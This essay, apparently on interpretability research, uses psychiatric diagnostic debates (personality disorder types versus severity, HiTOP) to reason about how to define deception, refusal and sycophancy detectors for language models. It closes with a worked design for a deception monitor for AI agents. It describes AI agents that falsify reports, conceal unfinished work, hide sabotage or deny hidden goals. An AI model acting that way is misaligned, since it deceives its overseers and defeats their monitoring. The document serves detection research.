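Merging the autism subtypes left autism itself as a category. The World Health Organization made a larger change to personality disorder in ICD-11 by abolishing the traditional types. Clinicians now rate the disorder's severity and can then describe the patient's traits. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) considered a similar change in 2013, but kept the types in the main part of DSM-5 and put the new model in a later section for emerging ideas.

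### Ten types that overlap

A personality disorder is a lasting pattern of problems in how people see themselves and relate to others. DSM-5 lists ten types: paranoid, schizoid, schizotypal, antisocial, borderline, histrionic, narcissistic, avoidant, dependent and obsessive-compulsive. Each has its own checklist. Borderline personality disorder, for instance, involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine features, which allows 256 combinations.

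Monaghan and Bizumic (2023), in *Dimensional models of personality disorders*, describe several problems with these types. People who qualify for one type usually qualify for others too, and researchers who looked for the types in the correlations between symptoms could not consistently find them.

The diagnostic thresholds are also uneven. Every symptom on a checklist counts equally, so two patients with the same number of symptoms can differ greatly in distress. One type can also require a more serious disturbance than another. Monaghan and Bizumic think many clinicians therefore rely on their own mental picture of each disorder.

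An estimated 21% to 49% of patients fit none of the types well and received the residual diagnosis "personality disorder not otherwise specified", much as children who fitted no other autism diagnosis received PDD-NOS. *ICD-11 Personality Disorders* reports that clinicians never used most of the categories in the previous ICD. An auditor who sorted deceptive transcripts into ten types and had to label a third of them "other" would have a similar reason to doubt the list of types, though this comparison is an inference.

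Shared traits could explain much of the overlap. *Cross-walking personality disorder types to ICD-11 trait domains* describes traits as building blocks that recur across the old types. Suppose one type is the sum of impulsiveness and hostility, and another is the sum of impulsiveness and anxiety. If the three traits are independent and vary equally, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.5, because half of the variance in each score comes from impulsiveness.

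### Two replacements

The DSM-5 alternative model's two main requirements for a diagnosis are at least moderate impairment in functioning and one or more elevated traits. The clinician first rates functioning in two areas that concern the self (identity and self-direction) and two that concern other people (empathy and intimacy). The scale runs from 0 (little or no impairment) to 4 (extreme), and 2 is moderate.

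Particular patterns of impairment and traits then define six named types: antisocial, avoidant, borderline, narcissistic, obsessive-compulsive and schizotypal. The draft that Medical Xpress (2011) reported had the same six. Patients who match none of the six types receive the diagnosis "personality disorder, trait specified" and a list of their traits. This removes the need for an uninformative residual group.

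In ICD-11, impairment alone is enough for a diagnosis. The clinician decides whether the patient has a personality disorder and rates it as mild, moderate or severe. Adding traits or a "borderline pattern" is optional.

| | DSM-5 alternative model | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Required for a diagnosis | At least moderate impairment and at least one elevated trait | Impairment amounting to at least a mild disorder |
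| Trait domains in both | Negative affectivity, detachment, disinhibition | Negative affectivity, detachment, disinhibition |
| Disregard for others | Antagonism | Dissociality |
| Remaining domain | Psychoticism (odd beliefs and perceptions) | Anankastia (rigid perfectionism) |
| Named types | Six | None, apart from the optional borderline pattern |

Negative affectivity is a tendency towards strong unpleasant emotions, detachment is withdrawal from people and feelings, and disinhibition is acting on impulse. In *Application of the ICD-11 classification of personality disorders*, Bach and First (2018) combine severity, pattern and traits to describe a 29-year-old woman as having a severe personality disorder with a borderline pattern and prominent negative affectivity, disinhibition and dissociality.

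ICD-11 offers fewer possible descriptions than the ten types did. Three levels of severity, five traits that are either prominent or not, and one optional pattern give 3 × 2⁵ × 2 = 192 descriptions, while ten overlapping types allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. ICD-11's advantage is that it records severity separately, whereas readers of the old diagnoses had to guess it from the number of types.

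Swales (2022) points out in *Personality Disorder Diagnoses in ICD-11* that ICD-11 treats personality as dimensional but still makes clinicians choose categories. This need not lose much information. If severity is normally distributed and we divide people into four equal groups scored 0 to 3, the group scores keep about 93% of the full score's correlation with an outcome, compared with 80% for a split at the median. Real severity levels will not contain equal numbers of people, so the actual loss will differ. An auditor who needs categories could likewise use four levels of deceptiveness and lose much less information than with a yes-or-no label.

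### Why the borderline pattern stayed

The first ICD-11 proposal had no borderline category. *The ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* recounts that the drafters left it out because researchers disputed whether it was a valid construct. The European Society for the Study of Personality Disorders was among those who objected to the omission. There was a large body of research on treating the disorder, and health authorities recognized the category.

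The compromise was an optional label based on the nine DSM features. *ICD-11 Personality Disorders* calls this a pragmatic response to senior researchers who did not want to lose a historically important concept. The working group believed that severity and traits could fully account for that concept. According to *Gender bias in assessing narcissistic personality*, the label's practical purpose is to identify people who may respond to certain psychotherapies.

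In Kendell and Jablensky's terms, the borderline pattern survived because of its usefulness, not its validity. It is less clear whether the pattern is useful in addition to severity, because the two seem closely linked. Suppose severity correlates at 0.7 with both the borderline pattern and a poor outcome. If the pattern adds nothing of its own, it will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with the outcome. Researchers who found a correlation of 0.5 and ignored severity could mistake it for strong support for the pattern.

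A label can predict a poor outcome without helping clinicians choose a treatment. To justify the label, researchers would need to show that a particular therapy outperforms the alternatives by more in patients with the pattern than in equally impaired patients without it. By the same reasoning, an auditor who adopts a broader score could keep a familiar detector for "sycophantic praise" if it identified the cases that a specific fix works on.

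### Agreement between clinicians

Both new models begin with a broad judgement, which should make agreement easier in one respect. In *An Analysis of Objectivity in the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab summarizes Kendler and Zachar's argument that broad diagnoses are more reliable and stable than narrow ones. For instance, two clinicians may agree that a patient has an anxiety disorder but disagree about which kind. The autism diagnoses fit this pattern, but depression shows that a broad diagnosis can still be unreliable.

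Most of the evidence on the new scales concerns kinds of reliability other than agreement between clinicians. Monaghan and Bizumic report that the main questionnaire for the DSM-5 traits has adequate internal consistency and that its five-part structure recurs across studies and populations. Internal consistency measures whether answers to related questions go together, not whether two clinicians who interview the same patient will both choose "moderate". Studies of a questionnaire for the ICD-11 traits come closer to testing agreement between clinicians, because they compared patients' ratings with clinicians' ratings and found that the two largely converged.

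This research relies mainly on self-report questionnaires, and work on the alternative model relies mainly on one of them, the Personality Inventory for DSM-5. A structure that appears repeatedly could therefore partly reflect the questions in that inventory, just as dictionaries trained in the same way can share an artefact. Monaghan and Bizumic recommend more interviews, ratings by people who know the patient, and repeated measurements over time.

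### What severity predicts

Severity appears to predict functioning better than the types do. Monaghan and Bizumic cite studies in which global severity ratings estimated patients' psychosocial impairment better than specific diagnoses did. Other studies linked severity to prognosis and found that severity rose and fell with patients' clinical state.

Part of this advantage is built in, since a severity rating already describes problems with goals and relationships and is therefore bound to resemble a clinician's rating of how well the patient copes with work and other people. The findings on prognosis are stronger evidence, because a later outcome is not part of the definition of severity. Ideally, the people measuring the outcome would not know the original rating. The comparison would ideally also count symptoms of each of the ten types instead of using only yes-or-no diagnoses, since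 otherwise the new model could predict outcomes better simply because it uses a scale.

Severity and traits may not be separate things. Monaghan and Bizumic describe a study by Hopwood and colleagues in which each of four traits matched one area of impairment: disinhibition matched self-direction, antagonism matched empathy, detachment matched intimacy, and neuroticism matched identity. Some questions on severity and trait questionnaires are also almost interchangeable. A severity questionnaire includes "Getting close to others has little appeal to me", and a trait questionnaire includes "I don't deal with people unless I have to".

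Researchers who built the first questionnaire to cover both parts of the final ICD-11 model also found that three dimensions could describe the severity and trait items together: problems with the self, problems with other people, and outwardly directed problems. Separating a disorder's severity from its form is convenient for clinicians, but the two may not correspond to distinct sets of features.

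A single severity rating can also hide differences between patients. Two patients might receive the same rating even though one has serious difficulties only in relationships and the other has moderate difficulties with both relationships and identity. Monaghan and Bizumic suggest that guidelines may be needed for when an overall rating is meaningful, as there are for IQ scores when a person's abilities are very uneven.

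Aftab argues in *What Is Disordered in a Personality Disorder?* (2026) that these disorders are primarily disturbances in how people relate to themselves and others, rather than disorders of personality as a whole. On that view, impairment defines the disorder and traits only describe it, which favours the ICD-11 rule over the DSM-5 requirement for an elevated trait.

### Ratings by clinicians and results for patients

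In several studies, clinicians applied the old and new DSM-5 models to the same patients and rated how useful each was. Some studies used written case descriptions, and others used patients from the clinicians' own practices. Clark et al. summarize Bornstein and Natoli's meta-analysis of these studies in *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence*.

| Clinicians' rating | Result |
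|---|---|
| Covering all of the patient's personality problems | New model better |
| Describing the patient's overall personality | New model better |
| Communicating with the patient | New model better |
| Formulating an intervention | New model better |
| Communicating with other professionals | No difference |
| Planning treatment | No difference |
| Ease of use | No difference |

The equal ratings for ease of use are evidence against the objection that traits are too complicated. But the ratings may be sensitive to wording, because "formulating an intervention" and "planning treatment" sound like nearly the same task, and the new model did better on only one of them.

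They also measure clinicians' opinions, and all the clinicians knew which model was new. A clinician who fills in a detailed profile may feel that it describes the patient better, even if the patient's treatment does not change. Clinicians who choose one of their own patients already know that person well, so their ratings do not show whether the profile would help somebody meeting the patient for the first time.

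Better evidence would come from randomly assigning clinics to use one scheme or the other, then comparing patients' symptoms, functioning and dropout from treatment. Monaghan and Bizumic list field trials of treatment outcomes among the research still needed. *Personality Disorders in Criminal Offenders* found initial evidence that the new models are useful in forensic settings, but did not establish whether they are a better basis for prognosis than categories.

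The World Health Organization did not fully describe the new ICD-11 model until 2018, and countries began to adopt it in January 2022, so most of the early evidence for it was indirect and came from other measures of personality problems. *Case reports*, on combining the new models with an established form of treatment, notes that clinicians who do not specialize in personality disorders still use the categories, mainly because they do not know the traits well.

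The same distinction applies to interpretability tools, although these studies do not draw this inference. Auditors might prefer a detailed profile of deception latents because it gives them more to write about. Showing that the profile helps would require giving it to some auditors and a single score to others, then comparing how many planted faults each group finds.

### HiTOP, a hierarchy for all mental disorders

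Severity with traits beneath it is a small hierarchy. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a group of researchers launched in 2015, extends the idea to mental illness in general. It arranges problems by how they vary together across people:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| General factor (the "p factor") | A tendency towards all kinds of mental health problem |
| Spectra | Internalizing, externalizing, thought disorder |
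| Subfactors | Distress, fear |
| Syndromes | Groups of related symptoms, such as those of depression |
| Symptoms and traits | Insomnia, worry, impulsiveness |

Internalizing problems are inward ones such as sadness and anxiety, while externalizing problems include aggression and substance misuse. Within internalizing, low mood and general worry fall under distress, and phobias of particular things fall under fear. This kind of analysis does not find coherent clusters that match traditional diagnoses such as major depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, because each diagnosis mixes different symptoms and shares many of them with related diagnoses.

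Aftab cites two large tests of HiTOP's structure. A meta-analysis of 35 studies covering 23 DSM diagnoses produced a structure much like HiTOP, as did a survey of 14,762 people about individual DSM symptoms. Because the survey did not start from diagnoses, its agreement with the meta-analysis makes it less likely that the broad groups merely reflect DSM categories.

These findings support the groupings more than they support the hierarchy. In *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP*, Aftab explains that several statistical models can fit the same symptom data equally well, so those data alone cannot show that a hierarchy is the right arrangement. Other evidence could help, such as a biological marker related to a whole spectrum but not to any one syndrome within it. HiTOP's developers therefore test validity in two stages. They first check whether a group explains how symptoms vary together,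 then use outside evidence of the kind Robins and Guze proposed.

HiTOP allows thresholds at any level. A clinic could use the distress score to decide who gets an appointment and a narrower score to choose the treatment. The developers suggest cut-offs for mild, moderate and severe problems, but do not claim that they are natural. Taxometric studies mostly support dimensions over categories, and impairment seems to rise linearly with symptoms in most areas, so it provides no obvious cut-off either.

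### What the general factor might be

People with one kind of mental health problem tend to have others, and the general factor represents this tendency as a single score. On one interpretation, the factor is a cause, something in a person's biology or history that raises the risk of every disorder, so treating that cause could improve all of them.

Symptoms can show the same pattern without a common cause if they reinforce each other. Suppose a general cause g contributes to worry, insomnia, fatigue and low mood:

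symptom = 0.6g + influences specific to that symptom

If each symptom has a variance of 1 and g does too, every pair of symptoms has a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Now suppose there is no g, but each symptom rises by an eighth of the total of the other three:

symptom = influences specific to that symptom + ⅛ × (sum of the other three symptoms)

If the specific influences are independent and equally strong, every pair again has a correlation of 0.36. A factor analysis would find the same general factor in both cases.

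An intervention could distinguish these two explanations. Suppose a treatment acts only on sleep and lowers insomnia by six points. The other three symptoms stay the same if all four share a cause and do not affect each other, but each falls by one point if the symptoms reinforce each other. Real symptoms may do both, and a treatment for insomnia may also act on mood directly, so testing this in practice is harder.

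HiTOP takes no position on the cause. Aftab explains that a factor is mathematically just the variation that a set of measures share, and that the arrows in diagrams of these models stand for statistical associations.

A second interpretation is that the general factor measures severity. Somebody with depression, panic attacks and a drinking problem is usually worse off than somebody with only one of these, even if the three problems have separate causes. A total score can then help predict who will need the most care. Severity plays a similar role in ICD-11. Under this interpretation, the general factor also resembles the shared core of refusal latents, which does not show why a particular request was refused.

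The third possibility is that the statistics or the measurements produce the factor. Whenever all the measures in a study correlate positively, the component that explains the most variance gives them all positive weights, so a general factor will appear at the top whether or not anything general underlies the measures.

Answering habits can create the positive correlations. Suppose eight symptoms are unrelated, but some people tend to answer "yes" to everything, and this habit accounts for 20% of the variance in each answer. Every pair of answers then has a correlation of 0.20, and the first component explains

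(1 + 7 × 0.20) / 8 = 30%

of the variance, compared with 12.5% if the answers were uncorrelated. Getting information about different symptoms from different people would remove this kind of general factor, but not one that reflects a real cause or real severity.

These interpretations can all be partly true. A score inflated by answering habits could still predict hospital admissions, and a good index of severity need not be a target for treatment. *Beyond DSM Categories* separates the claims that a dimension describes how symptoms vary together, that it predicts something, and that it corresponds to a biological disease process. Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third. The index interpretation requires the least evidence and is enough for deciding who needs care.

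By inference, the shared component that Domingues and colleagues found across eight misaligned behaviours raises the same question. Changing one behaviour and checking whether the others change too would be more informative than another factor analysis. Researchers can do this directly in language models by steering or retraining them, an advantage over psychiatry.

### Plans for the next DSM

In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published five papers on the future of its diagnostic manual, the DSM. According to *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (American Psychiatric Association, 2026), the papers propose assessing patients in four parts: their circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. An APA committee also wants to rename the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. WBHM's *It's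 the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports that the next edition will be an online "living document" and that the APA has set no strict timeline.

The plan keeps diagnostic categories and adds dimensions. In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), Aftab quotes the committee's reason for keeping categories: "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options." The committee also accepts that symptoms vary in severity and that some, such as anxiety, occur across diagnoses. DSM-5 already had scales for such symptoms, but they were in the same back section as the alternative personality model, and readers often assumed they were optional.

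Clinicians would be able to make diagnoses at different levels of detail. A clinician with little information could record "psychosis" and a severity rating, and later replace this with "schizophrenia". In one of the committee's examples, a patient has prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The clinician rates the severity of each and records anxiety separately as a problem that cuts across them. An auditor could use the same format, recording "deceptive, severe" first and adding "omission" only when the transcript supports it, though this parallel is again an inference.

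The committee hopes that dimensions will also discourage people from treating the diagnoses as fixed entities. Andy (2026) reproduces passages from the committee's main paper in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, a post on a patient forum. In these passages, the committee concedes that critics have a valid point when they say that DSM categories do not follow natural divisions, but it concludes that no alternative is ready for adoption.

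Critics think the plan changes too little. *Notes from a South American Psychiatrist on the Future DSM* argues that the plan adds new parts around a diagnostic core but leaves the core's internal structure unchanged. Psychiatric Times (2026) includes the complaint that the committee largely ignores whether the diagnoses are valid. Aftab objects that the APA uses "dimension" loosely. A count of depression symptoms is a continuous score, but the symptoms may not belong together. In HiTOP, the symptoms in a dimension must belong together and be distinguishable from other groups. Aftab also finds it inexcusable that none of the four parts covers psychological factors such as personality traits.

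Personality disorder is under separate review. Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Steering Committee Considers Dimensional Approach to Personality Disorders* (2024) reported that an APA workgroup had recommended replacing all the types with a single diagnosis, "personality disorder", based on the severity of impairment. John Oldham, a workgroup member, had helped lead the group that proposed the alternative model in 2013, when the APA's trustees declined to adopt it as the official model.

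By December 2025, the steering committee had approved a draft, which still needed final approval from the APA. Oldham (2025) writes in *Personality Disorders Update* that the draft resembles the alternative model but focuses more on impairment in sense of self and relationships. *Wherefrom and Whither PD?* predicts that the DSM will formally adopt a dimensional model of personality disorder within about ten years.

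## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to choose

The World Health Organization chose to classify personality disorder by severity, with optional traits, but the other cases do not all support that scheme. The table shows the division that researchers or clinicians proposed in each of the nine cases and the main evidence on each criterion.

| Case | Division proposed | Reliability | Validity | Usefulness |
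|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | Finer latents as the dictionary grows | 30% to 94% of latents recur with a new seed | Many latents in large dictionaries break into parts | The best size differs between tasks |
| General and graded concepts | A general latent above narrow ones, or many latents along one scale | Different seeds may give different pieces of one curve | Models use years and temperature as continuous quantities | General latents miss cases (19% of words in one test) |
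| Sycophancy | Agreement and praise, and perhaps three motives | 0.18 for one expert's ratings, 0.96 for the average of 106 | Steering can change agreement or praise almost alone | Model rankings can reverse between benchmarks |
| Deception | One detector, or one for each of 16 types | The best probe on half of a dataset is best on the other half 45% of the time | Llama 3.3 70B has general and specific truth directions | Matching probes to types raises mean AUROC from 0.69 to at most 0.80 |
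| Refusal | 11 kinds, by reason | Directions rebuilt from new prompts have a cosine of at least 0.97 | Directions differ, but each makes Gemma refuse almost everything | Steering can change the reason that users see |
| Broad misalignment | One trait behind many behaviours | Replications on open models gave mixed results | One component explains 77.5% of the variance in eight behaviours, perhaps too high a figure | A shared latent can give warning when the main test scores 0% |
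| Depression | One diagnosis, or a score | Kappa of 0.28 between clinicians, 0.77 with a fixed interview | Most tests favour a dimension | Clinicians still have to decide whom to treat |
| Autism | Four diagnoses, then one, then four new classes | Kappa of 0.69 for the spectrum, while subtypes depended on the clinic | The new classes recur in a second sample and differ genetically | Their value for choosing treatment is unknown |
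| Personality disorder | Ten types, or severity with traits | Questionnaires are consistent, but there is little evidence on agreement between clinicians | Severity predicts functioning better than types do | Clinicians prefer the new model on four of seven ratings |

The figures in a column are not directly comparable, because a kappa, a cosine and a share of recurring latents measure different things. Still, a broad unit usually hides differences that matter for some purpose. For example, the general misalignment rate explained only 28% of the variance in deception. But the finest available division often has weak support. The 16 deception probes gave about four distinct signals, and the subtypes of depression were no more uniform than depression as a whole.

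The psychiatric cases have better evidence on whether people agree on a label, while the language-model cases have better evidence about causes.

### Where the criteria disagree

A division can be reliable without marking a difference in what the model does. Joad and colleagues could rebuild each refusal direction almost exactly from new prompts, yet in Gemma every direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Clinicians applied the autism diagnosis PDD-NOS inconsistently, but the children who received it still had milder autism on average, so even an unreliable label can carry information. Depression is a useful diagnosis even though most studies find no natural boundary around it.

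In dictionaries, clear labels and effective steering are only loosely related. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three open models. They scored each SAE on how well descriptions of its latents predicted where the latents activate, and how well the latents steered the model towards a concept without spoiling the text. The rank correlation was 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The relationship disappeared when the team selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about its next token.

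Clear labels do not guarantee reliability either. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs can look interpretable on their strongest examples but fail to activate on a paraphrase. The failures were concentrated in rare latents, and the latents in a larger dictionary can be less reliable.

### Messy clusters and imposed classes

When the criteria disagree, someone has to decide which matters most. Fried (2026) argues in *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that better data will not remove the need for that decision. The argument starts from biology, where no essential property defines a species. A crocodile without teeth, for example, is still a crocodile. Instead, some properties make others more likely, as when a giraffe's long neck requires an exceptionally strong heart. A group whose properties are linked in this way is a homeostatic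 property cluster. Because the links are only probable, members of a cluster differ from one another, and neighbouring clusters can overlap.

Fried thinks mental health problems have the same structure. Sleepless nights impair concentration, severe fears go with avoidance, and trauma can contribute to many problems at once. The resulting clusters are real, but people have to impose the diagnoses on them, and more than one way of doing so can be scientifically accurate.

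Biologists already use several definitions of a species. The naming code for animals relies on interbreeding, while the code for plants and fungi also uses physical form, because data on reproduction are not always available. In mental health, a clinician may need a diagnosis to guide treatment, while a policymaker may need one to determine who is eligible for services. Fried concludes that no single system will serve everyone best.

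Some groupings are still better than others. Lungfish are more closely related to cows than to many other fish, so "fish" groups animals by superficial resemblance. By analogy, latents whose labels all mention deception could resemble each other only superficially, with some responding to lies and others to spy novels.

Fried's account fits the evidence well, but so do some rival accounts. We would also expect poor agreement and overlapping diagnoses if distinct diseases existed and clinicians measured them badly. Fried's own data, 29 characteristics of 1,193 students, only illustrate the account.

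In *Categories vs Dimensions* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo object to assuming that mental illness is dimensional. They point out that ulcers and heart disease can both cause chest pain, but nobody concludes that the two form one dimension. They would count two conditions as distinct if most of their traits differ. On this basis, they treat schizophrenia and bipolar disorder as categories and most personality disorders as dimensions.

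Their warning about overlap is sound, but their rule is hard to apply because the result depends on which traits one counts. They also argue that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are categories because they are almost entirely genetic. That does not follow, because height is also strongly heritable and they list it as a dimension.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Fried accepts that some clusters separate much more cleanly than others. Giraffes and beavers, for example, are easier to separate than chimpanzees and bonobos. Researchers can therefore look for a gap in each case and, if they find none, choose the division that suits their purpose.

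### What a scale adds to a yes-or-no decision

Sonuga-Barke (2022), in *If it don't fit, don't force it?*, asks what dimensions would add if clinical decisions are unavoidably categorical. A clinician has to decide whether to offer a treatment, so any score must eventually become a yes or no. The decision also depends on more than symptom severity. In attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for instance, the clinician considers how long the symptoms have lasted, whether they are normal for the child's age and how much they impair daily life. Clinicians probably simplify such judgements by matching the patient to a typical case.

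Sonuga-Barke leaves open whether these decisions must be categorical. If they must, researchers using dimensions and clinicians using categories could lose the shared terms that let them learn from each other.

However, a yes-or-no decision requires only a threshold, and the measurement behind it can still be a scale. Suppose that a transcript has probability p of being deceptive, that missing a deceptive transcript has cost M and that a false alarm has cost F. An alarm is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that

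p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, which might suit a decision to have somebody read the transcript. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, as it might be when the response is to shut down a service, the threshold is 0.75. Someone should then read a transcript with a 0.3 probability of deception, but the service should not be shut down. A single label of "deceptive" or "honest" is not enough to make both decisions.

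*Clinical Features of Psychotic Disorders* (Ravichandran, Ongur and Cohen, 2020) provides a test with real decisions. Research staff rated the symptoms of 934 patients hospitalized for psychosis. The ratings formed four dimensions: mania, depression, positive symptoms (such as hallucinations) and negative symptoms (such as emotional withdrawal). These dimensions changed little when the team varied its statistical methods.

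Clusters of patients were much less stable. The preferred model had seven clusters. A standard calculation, which assumes that one of the 36 candidate models is correct, gave this model a probability of 1.00 of being the correct one. But the best model under stricter assumptions had nine clusters, and a different method gave three.

Ravichandran and colleagues then used each description, along with age and sex, to predict which types of drugs each patient was prescribed at discharge. The table shows the resulting AUROC values.

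| Predictors | Antipsychotics | Antidepressants | Mood stabilizers | Anti-anxiety drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimension scores | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| DSM diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Cluster | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Dimension scores and DSM diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Dimensions can add information even when the decision is yes-or-no, such as whether to prescribe a drug. The dimension scores predicted prescriptions of antipsychotics and antidepressants better than the diagnosis did. The diagnosis predicted prescriptions of mood stabilizers slightly better, perhaps because a diagnosis of bipolar disorder reflects past episodes, while the scores covered only current symptoms. Adding a patient's cluster to the dimension scores did not significantly improve the predictions.

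The symptom scales were designed to measure degrees of severity, which may have favoured the dimensions in this comparison, but the doctors presumably knew their patients' diagnoses, which would have favoured the DSM. The study also used the doctor's choice of drug as its outcome, so it does not show which description leads to better treatment.

We infer that an auditor could combine a deception score with a category based on the model's past, such as whether its developers had trained it on insecure code.

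### Where the comparison with psychiatry fails

Researchers can copy a model, change one thing and compare the results, which psychiatrists cannot do with a patient. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was true. The probe, trained on other kinds of falsehood, separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

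Copying transcripts also makes disagreements easier to interpret. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions, so they may have disagreed because the patient's answers changed. Two auditors can read the same transcript, so any disagreement comes from their own judgement.

A dictionary, on the other hand, can create divisions in a way that patients' symptoms cannot. *AlignSAE* (2025) measures how widely a concept is spread over a dictionary with

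effective number of latents = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is latent k's share of the concept's total activity. A concept spread evenly over 100 latents scores 100. In an ordinary SAE, six concepts had effective numbers in the hundreds to thousands. Further training with concept labels made their representation compact. The type of SAE also affects how many latents a concept needs. In their geometric study, Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 15 concepts needed several latents for the best match in a standard SAE. When they compared standard and TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best match for 12 of the 15.

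Psychiatric questionnaires also influence which factors researchers find, so this difference is partly a matter of degree. But an interpretability researcher can double the number of latents by changing one setting, without learning anything new about the model.

Some latents recur across dictionary sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, with only a few active at once. They prove that, with suitable sparsity and data, larger dictionaries should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Some general latents disappeared as dictionaries grew but returned in still larger ones.

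The matches are a reason not to dismiss every division as an artefact, although shared training methods could also produce some of them. However, if dictionaries recover common features first, a latent for a rare concept such as deception may appear only in a very large dictionary or in one trained on text that contains a lot of deception.

Models also change faster than disorders do. Fried describes diagnoses as moving targets that depend on culture and history, with shell shock as one example. A developer can change a model with a single round of training, and training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code altered its behaviour broadly. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a division of concepts that worked for one version of a model will work for the next.

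One way to reduce this problem is to keep the detector's model fixed. The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) puts AI agents under pressure in simulated email, shopping and other apps, then compares what they report with what they did. Its probes read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes transcripts from Gemini. The probes would still run if Gemini changed, but they can detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash picks up from the transcript, not what Gemini itself represents.

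### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure is an inference from the nine cases. It combines tests that researchers have used separately, but the combination is untested.

1. Name the decision. Specify who will act on the result, what they will do, and how costly a miss and a false alarm would be.
2. Test whether raters agree on the subtypes. Have people label the same cases independently, and calculate kappa for the broad concept and for each subtype. Merge subtypes that they cannot tell apart, but keep a record of the details they observed.
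3. Check that latents recur across dictionary sizes and random seeds. If they do not, monitor the region of activation space that they cover together, or train a probe instead.
4. Look for a break or a gradient. Ask raters to score cases from ordinary use on a scale, including borderline ones. Examine the underlying activations as well, because an SAE's encoder creates an artificial break at zero. Keep the score unless there is a clear gap.
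5. Test transfer and steering separately. A detector that works on new kinds of case may be suitable for monitoring even if steering with it fails.
6. Compare a broad detector, several narrow ones and a hierarchy on data that played no part in building them. Set the thresholds so that each whole system has the same false-alarm rate.

### Applying it to a deception monitor

Suppose a company runs AI agents and wants to select transcripts for staff to read. The staff have time for false alarms on 1% of honest transcripts.

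The company first has to say which behaviour worries it, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend. This is easy to get wrong because some tools don't measure what their names suggest. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the training data for several "deception" probes effectively made them lie detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately looked only for statements that a model believes to be false, so their probe is not meant to catch a misleading but true report. A company that worries about agents hiding unfinished work needs to test for such reports too.

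The company could start with the three subtypes in *AgentDecept*. Falsification is making a claim that the evidence contradicts, concealment is leaving out an important fact that the agent knew, and equivocation is obscuring such a fact with evasive wording. Its rules prevent double counting. If an agent imports eight files and reports importing all ten, that counts as one falsification, and the agent's silence about the two missing files does not count as a separate concealment.

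A language model judged each transcript three times. Across the nine agents tested, at least two judgements agreed on the type of deception in 414 of 424 deceptive transcripts. These included 343 cases of falsification, 69 of concealment and two of equivocation. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two raters who assigned types at random in these proportions would agree about 71% of the time. The judgements also came from the same model, so the company would still need to test agreement between people. Two cases are too few to justify a detector for equivocation.

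Latents for deception are probably too rare to rely on, so a probe is a better starting point. The company should also keep deception scores unless it finds a clear gap in the scores from ordinary transcripts, because it can convert them to labels later but can't recover them if it keeps only labels.

The probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* transferred poorly, but more varied training data may help. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 transcripts from 28 varied sources, and their best probe detected hidden sabotage by agents with an AUROC of 0.987. Most of their training data was artificial, but the result supports trying a broad detector before building many narrow ones. Steering doesn't matter for this decision because the company only wants to select transcripts.

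The false-alarm limit is also a reason to avoid unnecessary detectors. If five detectors each flag 1% of honest transcripts independently, the chance that at least one flags a given honest transcript is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

In 10,000 honest transcripts, this means about 490 false alarms instead of 100. To keep the total at 1%, each detector must have a rate of

1 − 0.99^(1/5) ≈ 0.2%

The total will be lower if the detectors tend to flag the same transcripts, so the company should measure it directly. It should also count false alarms per transcript, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn will flag about 18% of honest 20-turn transcripts if errors on different turns are independent.

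Detectors miss more cases at stricter thresholds. Suppose that scores for honest and deceptive transcripts follow normal curves of equal width, and that a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of deceptive transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, it catches only 29%. Each of five narrow detectors would need an AUROC of about 0.98 on its own type to catch 50% at that lower rate.

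The same assumptions give a rough estimate for Natarajan and colleagues' probes. With a 1% limit on false alarms, their general probe would catch about 5% of deceptive replies, and their best single probe about 7%. Sixteen independent probes, each with the optimistic average AUROC of 0.797 on its matching type, would catch about 2%, and four would catch about 5%. Even a large gain in AUROC may not make up for the stricter thresholds needed when several probes are used together.

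*AgentDecept* shows the same problem in practice. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, its falsification probe caught 21 of 37 cases. A combined detector, which raised an alarm if any of the three probes did, caught 14 of 39. The two extra probes could have found at most two additional cases, so including them lost more detections than it could add. The sample is small, but it shows why a company should compare whole systems as well as their parts.

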